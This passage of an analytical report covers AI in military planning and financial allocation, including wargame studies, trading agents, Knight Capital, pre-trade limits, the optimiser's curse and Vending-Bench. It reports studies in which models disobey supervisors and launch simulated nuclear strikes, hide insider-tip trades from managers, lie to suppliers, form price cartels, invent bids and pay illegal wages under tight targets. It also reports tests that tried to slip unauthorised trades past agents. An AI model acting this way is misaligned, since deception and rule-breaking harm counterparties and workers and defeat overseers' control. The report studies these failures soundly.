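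The Air Force already has some of the tools this would require. Its newer planning suite, KRADOS, runs on live data at some operations centres, but *Beyond Targeting* found no tool that manages the whole cycle. Edwards (2026), in *Cameron Stanley*, reports that the Pentagon's AI chief claims Maven now supports logistics and readiness. That was in September, two months after *Beyond Targeting* came out, so the gap between proposal and practice may be narrowing.

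### A missing crew record

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco give an example of how such a plan could fail. A target requires four JASSM-ERs, long-range missiles that only specially qualified crews may use. The software finds a squadron with two available pilots and two available F-35 fighters, each able to carry two of the missiles, so the plan looks feasible. But the squadron keeps its pilots' qualifications in its own files, which the software can't access. If one pilot lacks the qualification, the squadron can deliver only two missiles, and the planners may not find out until they phone to check.

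An optimiser can't apply a constraint that is missing from its database, so the programmers must decide what a blank entry means. If the software treats a pilot with no record as qualified, it will produce plans that nobody can fly. If it treats the pilot as unqualified, capable crews will stay on the ground. Marking the mission as provisional until someone at the squadron confirms the crew would be safer, but it gives up some of the speed that justified the software.

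Records like these are often kept in local spreadsheets, notebooks or somebody's memory. The units that hold them worry, reasonably, that outsiders will misread the figures or overlook their limits. A Pentagon review called for common data standards two decades ago. Since then, the armed forces have become much better at sharing intelligence and the positions of their units, but they have made little progress in sharing data on ammunition stocks, trucks and crew qualifications.

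### The memorandum of 9 January 2026

On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, ordered the Pentagon, now called the Department of War, to share its data. His memorandum, *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (Department of War, 2026), gave each part of the department 30 days to hand over catalogues of its data and explain how to get access. The department's AI office may order the release of any data to cleared users with a valid purpose, within security rules. Anyone who refuses a request from the office must justify the refusal to an under secretary within seven days.

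These orders address the right problem, but a catalogue is only a start, because it could list a squadron's training records without showing that half of them are out of date. Outsiders also can't easily tell how well units have complied. *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) reports that by November the AI office had become the Super Intelligence Office, and experts were urging the Pentagon to tell the public more about it.

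The rest of the memorandum is about speed. It calls for suppliers to deliver their newest AI models to the armed forces within 30 days of public release. It also creates a board that can waive any requirement not set by statute, and it lists testing among the obstacles to remove. The justification is that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". That argument is fair for sharing stock figures but weak for software that helps to plan strikes, because a new model may make different mistakes from the old one, and 30 days is little time to find them. War on the Rocks, a national security website, notes that the strategy postponed instructions on how to adopt the models.

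### Procurement and budgets

The memorandum also changes how the Pentagon divides money among its AI projects. The AI office must measure each system's usage and its effect on missions, and whether a system keeps its funding will depend largely on those measures. Exercises that make no meaningful use of AI face a funding review. Mission results are a sensible basis for funding, but usage is easy to inflate; a supply unit, for example, could raise its usage figures by having a chatbot rewrite routine emails.

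Less is public about AI in the wider defence budget. According to AFACPO's *January 9 memoranda set new direction for innovation data and artificial intelligence* (2026), a companion memorandum reorganises Advana, the department's data platform, and gives it a dedicated financial management component, partly to make the accounts easier to audit. Edwards also lists budgeting among Maven's new uses. This could mean anything from adding up spreadsheets to ranking programmes for cuts, which need very different levels of scrutiny.

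In March 2026, the deputy defence secretary ordered that Maven become a programme of record, which gives it a formal place in the budget. For the 2027 fiscal year, the Pentagon requested $2.3 billion for Maven and a related battle management platform, according to CSIS.

### Language models in simulated crises

Maven helps people decide how to attack a target, but researchers have also tested language models that decide whether to attack. In 2024, Rivera and colleagues put models in charge of fictional countries in a wargame. Most of the models escalated, often suddenly, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. The same year, Lamparth and colleagues found that models could be more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China.

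Those models are long out of date, but newer ones have behaved similarly. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a 2025 study of 12 later models, some of which disobeyed their supervisor's orders and launched simulated nuclear strikes, a problem that better reasoning did not eliminate. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) adapted the 2024 wargame to more realistic conflicts and to questions of legal and moral harm.

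Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had three models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intended action and then chose an action, which could differ from the announced one. Both sides acted at the same time. Their options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the game replaced a model's choice with a more extreme one, to simulate an accident or an unauthorised attack, and told only that model that the action was unintended.

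| Model | Crossed the threshold for tactical nuclear use | Crossed the threshold for threatening strategic nuclear strikes | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Gemini reached all-out war once, by deliberate choice. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, each time because the accident rule raised an already extreme choice to the maximum. No model chose any of the eight available concessions. The mildest action any model took was to return to its starting position.

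Deadlines appeared to make a large difference. GPT-5.2 crossed the tactical nuclear threshold in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. The games with deadlines also had different storylines, so time pressure may not explain the whole change. All the players were models, and the game had winners and losers, so the results can't show that models are more warlike than human leaders would be under the same rules.

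*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) uses many short questions instead of a few long games. Experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and the researchers varied which country the model was advising. Eight models answered every version five times, with the options in random order, producing about 380,000 answers.

The models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8% to 23% of their answers. The lowest share was for ERNIE, from the Chinese company Baidu, and the highest was for GLM, another Chinese model. Nearly all of these choices were threats, and every model chose nuclear use in less than 2% of its answers. The average share for threats and use combined was 31% when the models advised North Korea and about 10% when they advised the United States. The researchers note that some of that gap may reflect real differences in strategy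 between countries.

The models' inconsistency is more troubling. All five answers agreed on only 43% of the escalation questions. On 24% of them, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A commander who asks once can't tell whether asking again would produce the opposite advice. The language of the prompt can also affect the advice. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) presented the same crisis in different languages, and some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English.

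Fixed answer options make the models look more decisive than they might be. When Jensen and colleagues added "none of the above" to a sample of escalation questions, the models chose it 19% of the time. The study also had no human answers for comparison, and every model it tested is older than the best models of December 2026.

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said that people will keep control over the use of nuclear weapons, so a model is more likely to influence such a decision than to make it. These experiments are good evidence against relying on a single answer from a language model about how far to escalate. They provide little evidence about whether an optimiser should assign tankers to aircraft, because none of them tested a task like that.

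### Human judgement and machine speed

In *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), Avi Goldfarb and Jon Lindsay argue that AI makes people more important in war. AI makes prediction easier, but it works best when data is plentiful and the goal is clear. Those conditions are much rarer in war than in business, because the enemy hides, lies and changes tactics, and commanders may disagree about their goals. Armed forces that use AI for prediction therefore have a greater need for people who can decide what to predict and how to act on the predictions.

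Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco propose a similar division of work. They would automate the allocation of aircraft to missions that people have already planned, but they would leave choosing weapons and planning mission details to experienced planners because they think AI is unlikely to do either reliably. David Deptula, the principal attack planner for the 1991 air campaign against Iraq, told Task & Purpose, a military news website, that the critical distinction is between AI that supports the process of attack and AI that controls it.

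Others expect the faster side to win. Hegseth writes in his memorandum that "speed wins", and his under secretary for research, Emil Michael, says that speed "defines victory in the AI era", according to GovCIO Media & Research's *Hegseth Unveils 'Wartime Footing' for Military AI in Strategy Document*. The argument for speed is serious, because careful human judgement is of little use if it comes after the battle. For example, if one side can replan its air strikes in three hours and the other needs three days, the slower side will keep bombing places that its enemy has already left.

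Air defence is the best example in favour of machine speed. Since the 1980s, operators of the American Patriot and Aegis systems have been able to let them fire at incoming missiles automatically, because waiting for a person to approve each shot could be fatal. But stopping a missile is also an unusually well-defined task, with a clear objective and radar data to work from, so Goldfarb and Lindsay's argument implies that automation should work there.

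AI greatly increased the speed and scale of American strikes throughout the air campaign against Iran. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) judges that this neither brought strategic success nor changed how America fights. Because the American advantage in speed was so large, the result suggests that speed alone doesn't win wars. But this is only one war, and speed might matter more against an equally well-armed opponent.

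Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco argue that faster planning seldom improves operations much unless commanders also change who makes decisions and who checks them. An air force that plans tomorrow's flights in minutes may still wait hours for a colonel to review the plan, and its commanders will be tempted to cut the review.

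## How AI systems allocate money

A trading firm can complete a purchase less than a second after a piece of news comes out, without a person reviewing the decision. The steps in between are much the same as in a factory or an air force, and any of them can fail while the others work perfectly.

### From signal to order

Suppose a fund has $1 million to divide between cash and the shares of two oil companies. It starts with signals, which are any information that might help predict returns, such as recent prices, company accounts or satellite photographs of oil tanks. A learned model uses the signals to forecast each share's excess return, which is its return minus what the fund would earn on cash. An optimiser converts the forecasts into position sizes, the amounts to hold in each share. Risk software then checks the new positions against the fund's limits, such as the maximum percentage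 of its money it can hold in one company. Execution software then sends the orders to an exchange, usually in small pieces, because one large order would push up the price before the fund had finished buying.

A person may approve the result at any of these points or at none. Choosing position sizes, the step Markowitz's mathematics covers, can turn a small forecasting error into a very large trade.

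### How a small change in a forecast moves a large sum

The standard rule picks the position sizes that maximise the portfolio's expected excess return minus γ/2 times its variance. The solution is

w = (1/γ)Σ⁻¹μ

Here w lists the weights, which are the shares of the fund to put in each asset. The rest stays in cash. A negative weight means selling short, where the fund borrows shares and sells them, and profits if their price falls. The vector μ lists the forecast excess returns. The covariance matrix, Σ, records how much each asset's return varies and how closely the assets move together, and Σ⁻¹ is its inverse. The number γ measures how much the investor dislikes risk, and doubling it halves every position.

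Suppose A and B each have a volatility of 20% a year, their returns have a correlation of 0.9, and γ is 2. If the model forecasts an excess return of 5% for each, the rule puts about 33% of the fund in each. If the forecast for A rises to 6% and nothing else changes, the weights become about 99% in A and −26% in B.

The reason is easier to see by working out the total and the gap separately. For two assets with the same volatility σ and correlation ρ, the rule gives

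w₁ + w₂ = (μ₁ + μ₂) / (γσ²(1 + ρ))

w₁ − w₂ = (μ₁ − μ₂) / (γσ²(1 − ρ))

The new forecasts raise the total holding only from 66% to 72%, but the gap between the two holdings grows from zero to 0.01 / (2 × 0.04 × 0.1), or 125 percentage points. With uncorrelated shares, it would have been 12.5 points. When two shares move almost in step, buying one and shorting the other looks like a nearly safe profit, so the optimiser takes large positions on even small differences in their forecast returns.

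To follow the new plan, the fund has to buy $658,000 of A and sell $592,000 of B. A difference of one percentage point therefore leads a $1 million fund to make $1.25 million of trades. No model can reliably estimate a difference that small from past returns alone. The gap between the two shares' returns has a volatility of about 9% a year, so even 80 years of independent data would leave a standard error of one percentage point.

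Fund managers therefore put limits on the rule. A ban on short selling changes the allocation to 75% in A and none in B, and a cap of 50% on any one share changes it to 50% and 17.5%. Moving both forecasts halfway towards their average gives 67% and 5%. Because the same forecasts can produce such different portfolios, whoever sets the limits may have more control over the money than whoever builds the forecasting model.

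### Trading, portfolios, loans and budgets

| Activity | What the system decides | When the result becomes clear | How to undo a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trading | Which orders to send over the next seconds or days | Within seconds or days | Trade back, usually at a worse price |
| Portfolio management | How to divide savings among assets | After years, because luck hides skill | Sell gradually |
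| Lending | Who may borrow, how much and at what rate | After months or years, as borrowers repay or default | Difficult, because the contract binds the lender |
| Corporate budgeting | Which factories, products or departments get money | After years, if ever | Often impossible once the factory exists |

In lending, the main forecast is the probability that a borrower will default. Suppose a bank lends $10,000 for a year at 10% interest and loses $6,000 if the borrower defaults. Ignoring the bank's costs, the loan is worth making only if the probability of default is below about 14%. If a model estimates 10% for a borrower whose real probability is 20%, it will approve a loan with an expected loss of $400. The bank never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid, so its records are a poor guide to whether it refuses too many.

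Mills (2026), in *Should AI agents be making financial decisions?*, interviews Maik Taro Wehmeyer, the chief executive of Taktile, which sells decision software to banks and insurers. Wehmeyer would use agents to read scattered documents, fixed rules where the answer must never vary, and people for unusual cases. He warns that a lender can raise the share of cases it handles automatically while also approving more bad loans. He is right, because the lender saves time immediately but may not see the defaults for a year.

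Corporate budgeting is the form of financial allocation least suited to automation. A company may have only a few past projects like the one it is considering. The managers who supply the forecasts usually want the money, so they have a reason to distort the figures, as do power station owners who submit their own costs.

### What language models change

A traditional trading algorithm might buy a share whenever its average price over ten days rises above its average over fifty. Anyone can read that rule, and the same prices always produce the same order. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) describes much more capable agents, built on language models, that take in news, prices and charts, recall past trades, reason about what to do, place an order and adjust to the result. Users can instruct them in ordinary English.

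A firm that trades through AI agents gives up much of the usual basis for supervising its software. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Observability in Finance*, point out that supervision of trading software has assumed written logic, positions that the firm checks daily against its books, and a tested version that behaves the same way until someone changes it. Agents undermine all three assumptions. They keep memories that shape later orders, and the company that supplies the model can update it without the trading firm doing anything.

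Running an agent again may not reproduce its decision either. In one experiment that Ren and colleagues review, researchers reran agents on identical financial tasks more than 4,700 times. Frontier models were consistent between 50% and 96% of the time. Small models were almost perfectly consistent but gave the right answer only 20% to 42% of the time, so consistency alone doesn't make an agent trustworthy.

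A manager can't rely on the agent's own explanation either. When researchers gave GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, an illegal insider tip in a simulated trading job, it used the tip in most runs and usually hid the real reason for the trade from its manager. Agents are also easy to mislead. In another test, 69% of fake news items reached the agent's decision-making, and 27% changed the trade.

### Backtests and live results

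Researchers usually test a trading strategy with a backtest, which applies it to past prices and calculates what it would have earned. This is risky with a language model because its training data may describe what happened next. When researchers gave one model company earnings calls from 2019, it listed COVID-19 as a business risk. Instructing it to ignore later events did not help.

This contamination can account for much of an agent's apparent skill. Ren and colleagues cite a study in which agents' Sharpe ratios, a measure of excess return per unit of volatility, fell by 51% to 62% once the test moved past the end of the models' training data. But contamination doesn't explain all of the apparent skill. When researchers built a model for each year using only text published by then, the Sharpe ratio was still 0.95, compared with 1.53 and 1.76 for two unrestricted models. The bias was modest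 for predicting the next day's returns from news.

Backtests have older problems too. Many early studies of language model traders covered only three to eight shares over a few months. When researchers tested such strategies on more than 100 shares over 20 years, most of the advantage disappeared. Of the 80 trading systems that Xia and colleagues examined most closely, 50 had a documented split between earlier and later data, and 47 explicitly accounted for trading costs. Those costs could wipe out the profit of a strategy that trades as heavily as the formula for A and B.

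Live tests avoid contamination because nobody knows future prices. In the Alpha Arena contest, six leading models traded real money in contracts that track cryptocurrency prices. Most lost money over a short season, and their stated confidence did not predict their results. This is a problem for an agent that sizes its positions by its confidence, because it will bet the most when it is most overconfident.

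Other live tests are less conclusive. In DeepFund, only one of nine models made money over 24 trading days, but the American stock market fell by 6.9% in that time. The first version of the StockBench study reported that most models did worse than buying and holding shares. The revised version reported that most did better, though against a benchmark that had earned only 0.4%. GPT-4.1 had the best return on shares in one test but lost more than 30% on prediction markets, where people bet on events.

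All of these tests are too short to settle whether an AI agent can beat a cheap index fund. A strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of 0.5, respectable for a fund, needs about 16 years of results before its average return is likely to be two standard errors above zero. Some of the tested models, such as GPT-4.1, are also far behind the best models of December 2026. The live results so far give no good reason to expect an agent to beat the index fund, but they don't rule out that a current one would.

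### Who uses trading agents

Small investors have begun letting AI agents trade for them without waiting for the evidence. Robinhood, an American broker, began letting customers connect their own AI agents to its platform in May 2026. By 29 September, more than 150,000 customers, or about one in 200, had opened accounts for agents to trade in, according to Robinhood (2026). Agents were using the company's tools almost 30 million times a day, or around 200 times per account, but this includes minor uses such as looking up a price, so the figure doesn't show how much they traded.

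Robinhood then announced agents for people with no technical skill. *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (Roberts, 2026) describes a demonstration in which customers could choose an OpenAI or Anthropic model and give it orders such as "Buy $200 of Ford stock". The agent can spend only the money in a separate account. Customers approve each trade by default, but they can switch approval off and fully delegate trading within that account. A planned feature will let an agent repeat a strategy day and night.

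Most people seem warier than Robinhood's early adopters. *Three-quarters of UK adults would let AI handle financial tasks* (Ingham, 2026) reports that few of the UK adults polled would let an AI assistant move their savings or trade investments.

Professional firms are cautious too. In October, British regulators published their fourth survey of the subject, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) gives these figures for firms that completed the full survey:

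| Use of AI agents | Share of firms |
|---|---|
| To support decisions that people control | 80% |
| To act within defined restrictions | 46% |
| With conditional autonomy | 22% |
| With broad autonomy | 2% |

Only about 100 firms completed the survey, and they described their own systems. Fewer than one in ten expected to let agents execute trades within a year, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese summary of a *Financial Times* report. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades on its own. That claim presumably refers to newer kinds of AI, since large trading firms have used automated algorithms for decades.

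A June survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit group, appears to contradict this. It found that 62% of financial firms had deployed agents and that 93% of those firms gave their agents autonomy, CIO Dive reports. The two surveys probably define autonomy differently. For example, an agent allowed to refund a customer up to $50 without approval could count as autonomous in one survey but restricted in the other.

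### The Bank of England's assessment

The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee looks for threats to the financial system as a whole. In its *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026*, published in April 2026, the committee found little evidence that firms were using advanced AI, such as language model agents, in a way that posed systemic risk. In particular, it saw little sign of such AI making core decisions in lending, insurance, trading or investment. One key reason was that firms considered the technology too hard to interpret and predict for the gains to justify the risks.

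The committee also expected the risks to grow, perhaps quickly. It noted that a firm deciding whether to use agents may ignore harm to others, such as more payment fraud or sharper market movements. It asked for further work on agents in payments and financial markets.

The Bank's later statements sound more worried, but they do not reverse the finding. In June its deputy governor, Sarah Breeden, said that trading agents might need new regulation because they could amplify market swings by reacting in unison (Constantin, 2026, *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns*). The Bank's November *Financial Stability Report* (2026) describes AI agents as more sophisticated and cites recent incidents as evidence of how hard they are to control. The committee still considered the use of agents in systemically important functions limited, as Business Quarter reports,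 and called for safeguards to develop as agents gain authority.

This is reassuring about the present, but the restraint is voluntary. Firms could abandon it within months if agents become more predictable or a few rivals start making money with them. The finding also covers only advanced AI, and a firm can lose a fortune through automated orders that don't use it.

### Knight Capital

In 2012 Knight Capital handled about a tenth of all trading in American shares. Its order router, a program called SMARS, split incoming orders into smaller ones and sent those to exchanges. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American markets, reconstructed the firm's failure in an October 2013 order.

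The failure began with a feature called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but left in the router. A counter was supposed to stop Power Peg once it had bought or sold all the shares in the original order. In 2005 programmers moved the counter to another part of the software and did not retest Power Peg, which could then keep sending orders indefinitely.

In July 2012 Knight wrote new code for a trading programme that the New York Stock Exchange would launch on 1 August. The programmers meant the new code to replace Power Peg, and they reused the flag (a marker on an order) that had once switched Power Peg on. The technician who installed the code missed one of the router's eight servers. No second person checked the installation, and Knight had no rule requiring such a check.

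On 1 August, about an hour and a half before the market opened, Knight's computers began emailing staff an error message that mentioned Power Peg. They sent 97 of these emails. Knight had not designed them as alarms, and nobody acted on them.

When trading began at 9:30, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly. The eighth started Power Peg, which kept sending orders regardless of how many shares it had already traded. Knight's engineers tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven working servers, which caused the flag to start Power Peg on those as well.

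In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or roughly 1,500 trades a second. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and about $3.15 billion of short positions. It lost more than $460 million. Investors rescued the firm with $400 million within a week, and it merged with a rival the next year.

Knight had a $2 million limit on the account where the positions piled up, but no software enforced it. At that morning's average rate, the positions would have passed the limit in about a second. Staff had to watch them on a monitoring system that raised no automatic alarm and fell behind when trading was heavy. The firm needed software that compared the orders leaving the router with those that had entered it, and stopped everything when they didn't match. Better forecasts would not have helped, because the customers' orders were ordinary.

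### Pre-trade limits

The SEC's Market Access Rule (Rule 15c3-5), adopted in 2010, already required Knight to have effective controls. Knight was the first firm the SEC charged with breaking the rule. The penalty was $12 million, much less than the trading loss.

The rule covers brokers that trade directly on an exchange or give customers access to one. Before an order reaches the market, the broker's systems must reject it if it would take the customer or the broker past a preset credit or capital limit. They must also reject apparent duplicates and orders with an implausible price or size. Suppose a broker sets a maximum of $500,000 per order and $2 million in total. A customer who has already used $1.8 million sends an order for $300,000. The order is within the per-order limit, but the software must block it because it would bring the total to $2.1 million.

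Brokers must also block trades that the law forbids a customer to make. They must keep the financial limits under their own control, review the whole system regularly, and have the chief executive certify it every year. The SEC lets brokers choose the size of the limits, so a careless firm can set one far too high to protect it, even if its software works.

The European Union's equivalent is a set of technical standards called RTS 6, in force since 2018. It requires investment firms to test trading algorithms before using them, apply pre-trade controls, monitor trading in real time and keep records, as Ren and colleagues note. The controls include limits on the price, value and volume of each order and on the number of messages a firm sends to an exchange. Firms must also have a "kill switch" that can cancel all their outstanding orders at once. The provision most relevant to a case like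 Knight's requires the software to disable a strategy after it has run a set number of times, until a designated person turns it back on.

Trading systems need to block mistaken orders, not just warn about them, because traders can dismiss warnings. In May 2022, a Citigroup trader in London meant to sell $58 million of shares and accidentally created an order for $444 billion. The bank's systems blocked $255 billion of it and passed the rest to a trading algorithm, which sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the order. A pop-up had listed 711 warnings, but the trader could dismiss it without scrolling down to read them all. British regulators fined the bank about £62 million.

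The same distinction applies to language model agents. Ren and colleagues describe a test with 36 attempts to get an unauthorised trade past an agent. An agent with no outside control accepted all 36, and one with the rules written into its instructions accepted 20. When separate software had to authorise each trade, none of the attempts succeeded, and all eight legitimate trades went through. This was a small test of one mechanism, but the result agrees with the beer game, where budget caps outside the model also worked well.

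Choosing the right limit matters as much as enforcing it. If an agent may lose up to $1,000 on any one trade, it can lose $900 on each of 100 trades, or $90,000 in total, without breaking the rule or giving anyone a reason to check. The firm also needs a cap on total losses.

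## How a wrong objective or estimate distorts a plan

Hard limits cap the damage a bad plan can do, but they don't improve the plan. Three faults can spoil it. The objective may omit something people want, as when a factory counts only finished trucks and sends no steel to spare parts for the trucks it has already sold. An estimate, such as the price a product will sell for, may be wrong. Or an agent may break a rule to reach its target, such as by buying steel from a banned supplier because it is cheaper. People often call all three "misalignment", but the shared name is unhelpful because fixing one does little for the others.

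### A wrong value in the steel plan

The best plan for the factory's 100 tonnes of steel was 30 trucks and 40 batches of shells, worth 230. Suppose a clerk enters the value of a batch as 2.6 instead of 2. Trucks are still worth 2.5 per tonne of steel, but shells now appear to be worth 2.6, so the optimiser puts all the steel into shells. It reports a value of 260, but the 100 batches are really worth 200. Because of the typing error, the factory produces 30 less in value than under the best plan, a loss of 13%.

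The optimiser's proof of optimality is sound for the figures it was given, because the value of any plan under those figures equals 2.6 × (2x + y) − 0.2x, which can't exceed 260.

The damage depends less on the size of the error than on whether it pushes the entry past 2.5, the point at which the plan changes. An entry of 2.48, which is 24% too high, leaves the plan unchanged, but 2.52, which is 26% too high, removes every truck. An entry of 1, half the true value, would still have produced the right plan. Portfolios can be even more sensitive. In one case, a change of one percentage point in a forecast led a fund to trade more than its entire value.

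The false figure also affects decisions outside the plan. It raises the shadow price of steel from 2 to 2.6, so the steel for the workshop's new trailer appears to cost 7.8 instead of 6. The trailer is worth 7, so the foreman wrongly turns it down.

If the factory sells the shells, its managers will learn within a month that the shells sell for only 2, not 2.6. They still won't see the 230 the factory gave up, because nobody built the trucks. And if 2.6 is a ministry's opinion of how badly the army needs shells, there will never be a sale price to check it against.

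### The optimiser's curse

The clerk's error was bad luck, but even with careful estimates, an optimiser tends to choose options whose value has been overestimated. An option often ranks highest partly because its estimate is too high. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that the chosen option should on average turn out worse than estimated, even if every individual estimate is unbiased.

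Smith and Winkler's simplest example of the optimizer's curse, quoted in the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Optimizer's curse*, has three options that are all worth zero. Each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. Whoever picks the option with the highest estimate will expect to gain 0.85 on average, but will gain nothing. With ten worthless options the average disappointment is about 1.5, and with a hundred about 2.5. A system that searches through more plans will therefore overestimate the value of its chosen plan by more, unless its estimates also improve. The curse weakens when some options are much better than others. Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to their paper replaced some of the simulated figures but did not change this pattern.

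Zillow's trouble with overvalued houses was closely related, except that the homeowners did the selecting.

The standard remedy is Bayesian, and Muehlhauser (2011), in *The optimizer's curse and how to beat it*, sets it out for general readers. Before looking at the estimates, the planner writes down what comparable options have usually been worth. Each estimate then moves towards that average, and noisy estimates move furthest. If true values are normally distributed with mean m and standard deviation τ, and an estimate V has a normal error with standard deviation σ, the best guess at the true value is

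m + k(V − m), where k = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

Suppose a company's past product lines were worth 100 on average (in thousands of dollars), with a standard deviation of 20, and it can afford one new line. A variant of an existing product has an estimate of 120 with a standard error of 10, and a new kind of product has an estimate of 140 with a standard error of 40. For the variant, k is 400/500, or 0.8, so the best guess is 116. For the new kind of product, k is 400/2,000, or 0.2, so the best guess is 108. The company should choose the variant, even though its raw estimate is lower.

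If the two estimates had been equally noisy, the correction would have lowered both without changing their order. The company would have chosen the same product, but with a more realistic budget.

The weak point is the starting average, which hierarchical Bayesian analysis estimates from the whole set of options. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a statistician's blog post, notes that Smith and Winkler used this approach. The approach works well for a firm with hundreds of similar loans, but a company deciding on its first overseas factory has no similar options to draw on and would largely have to guess the average.

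### A health programme that used cost as a proxy for need

Correcting for noise does not help when an estimate is accurate but measures the wrong thing. American hospitals and insurers run programmes that give chronically ill people access to specially trained nurses and extra primary-care visits. Places are limited, so they use software to rank patients. Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* explains that the designers of one widely used product used previous patients' spending as a proxy for medical need.

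*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer et al., 2019) compared the product's scores with patients' health records at a large teaching hospital. The software did not use race, and it predicted costs about equally well for Black and White patients. But Black patients cost about $1,800 less a year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because they had poorer access to care. A Black patient therefore had to be sicker to get the same score. At the threshold for automatic enrolment, Black patients had 26% more chronic illnesses than White patients.

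A simulation measured the size of the distortion by repeatedly replacing healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it. Removing the disparity this way would have raised the Black share of patients selected for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

Changing the proxy removed part of this disparity. The researchers trained new versions of the software on the same hospital's data. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the software predicted cost, and 26.7% when it predicted the number of chronic illnesses. The researchers also worked with the manufacturer on national data, where combining predicted health with predicted cost reduced the excess illness among Black patients at a given score by 84%.

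These results are old and come from a fairly simple forecasting model, but they are the best evidence in this field. The product was in real use, so its designers' choice of what to predict decided who got a nurse, and the researchers could measure what the designers had left out.

### Vending-Bench

The hospital software could only produce a score. A language model agent can also send emails, withhold payments and make deals, so it has many more ways to raise the number it must maximise.

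*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tested whether models could run a simulated vending machine for months. Each task, such as ordering drinks or setting a price, was easy on its own, but models often failed to keep doing them sensibly. Every model failed in some runs, for instance because it forgot an order or misread a delivery date.

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* makes the simulated vending machine business harder to run. An agent starts with $500 and has one simulated year. Some suppliers quote unreasonable prices or try to substitute different goods, others go out of business, and customers demand refunds. The run ends if the agent fails to pay the machine's $2 daily fee for more than ten days in a row. According to its instructions, the agent will be judged only on its bank balance at the end of the year. In a version called the Arena, several agents run machines at the same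 location and can email one another.

Scores have risen fast. Grok 4.3 finished with an average of $35, and a few versions later Grok 4.7 made $10,537. There is still plenty of room above the best model, since Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy would earn about $63,000, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. Each score averages only five or six runs. In September 2026, Andon Labs reported these balances and this conduct:

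| Model | Average final balance | Reported conduct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers; kept goods it had not paid for |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Proposed or joined price cartels in all six Arena games |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals; refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers and refused refunds; rejected collusion about 30 times |

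Models often misremember prices, so Andon Labs counted a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the text the model was working with, or if the model's reasoning showed that it had made the number up. In one run, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a soda, and its supplier had refused its request for $1.00. It then told a competing supplier that it was paying $1.00, and the competitor matched that price.

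TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Opus 5 also invented supplier bids while building up what was then a record balance.

The models' reasoning suggests that they usually know the rules they break. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes a run in which Claude Fable 5 called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", and later considered proposing a price agreement to a rival and calling it "market stabilization". In a separate set of business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Claude Opus 4.8. Yet Fable 5 refused to commit insurance fraud even when the testers tried to make it.

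Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that Opus 4.8 behaved better than its predecessors and earned less. Opus 5.5 stopped forming cartels and also earned less than the model before it. But the highest scorer never lied, and Fable 5 lost in the Arena to two models that started no cartels. The models differ in too many ways to tell from these scores whether cheating raises profit. A buyer who compares agents only by profit won't learn how they made it.

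### Targets that no lawful plan can meet

Telling an AI to maximise profit does not always lead to misconduct. In *CoffeeBench* (2026), agents running rival coffee roasters had the sole aim of maximising net income. The researchers saw no misconduct, and no agent sent its rival a message. A fixed target can be more dangerous, because at some point an agent may be able to meet it only by breaking the rules.

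*When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (2026) tested AI agents that set wages in a simulated labour market with a legal minimum of 2,320 yuan. The researchers lowered the target for labour costs every ten periods, ending at 2,200 yuan a worker. Five of the eight models then paid an illegal wage. In matching runs where the target never fell below the legal minimum, all the models paid legal wages throughout. The comparison is convincing because the two sets of runs differed only in the target. Compliance collapsed within a single step rather than gradually, so earlier results would have given a manager no warning.

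An optimiser given the same figures would instead have reported that no feasible plan existed, because it treats constraints as absolute and the target conflicts with the minimum wage. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) argues that a language model may weigh a rule against its goal, for example weighing a requirement to buy from a certified vendor against saving the company money. If that is right, a demanding enough target will outweigh almost any rule that exists only in the instructions.

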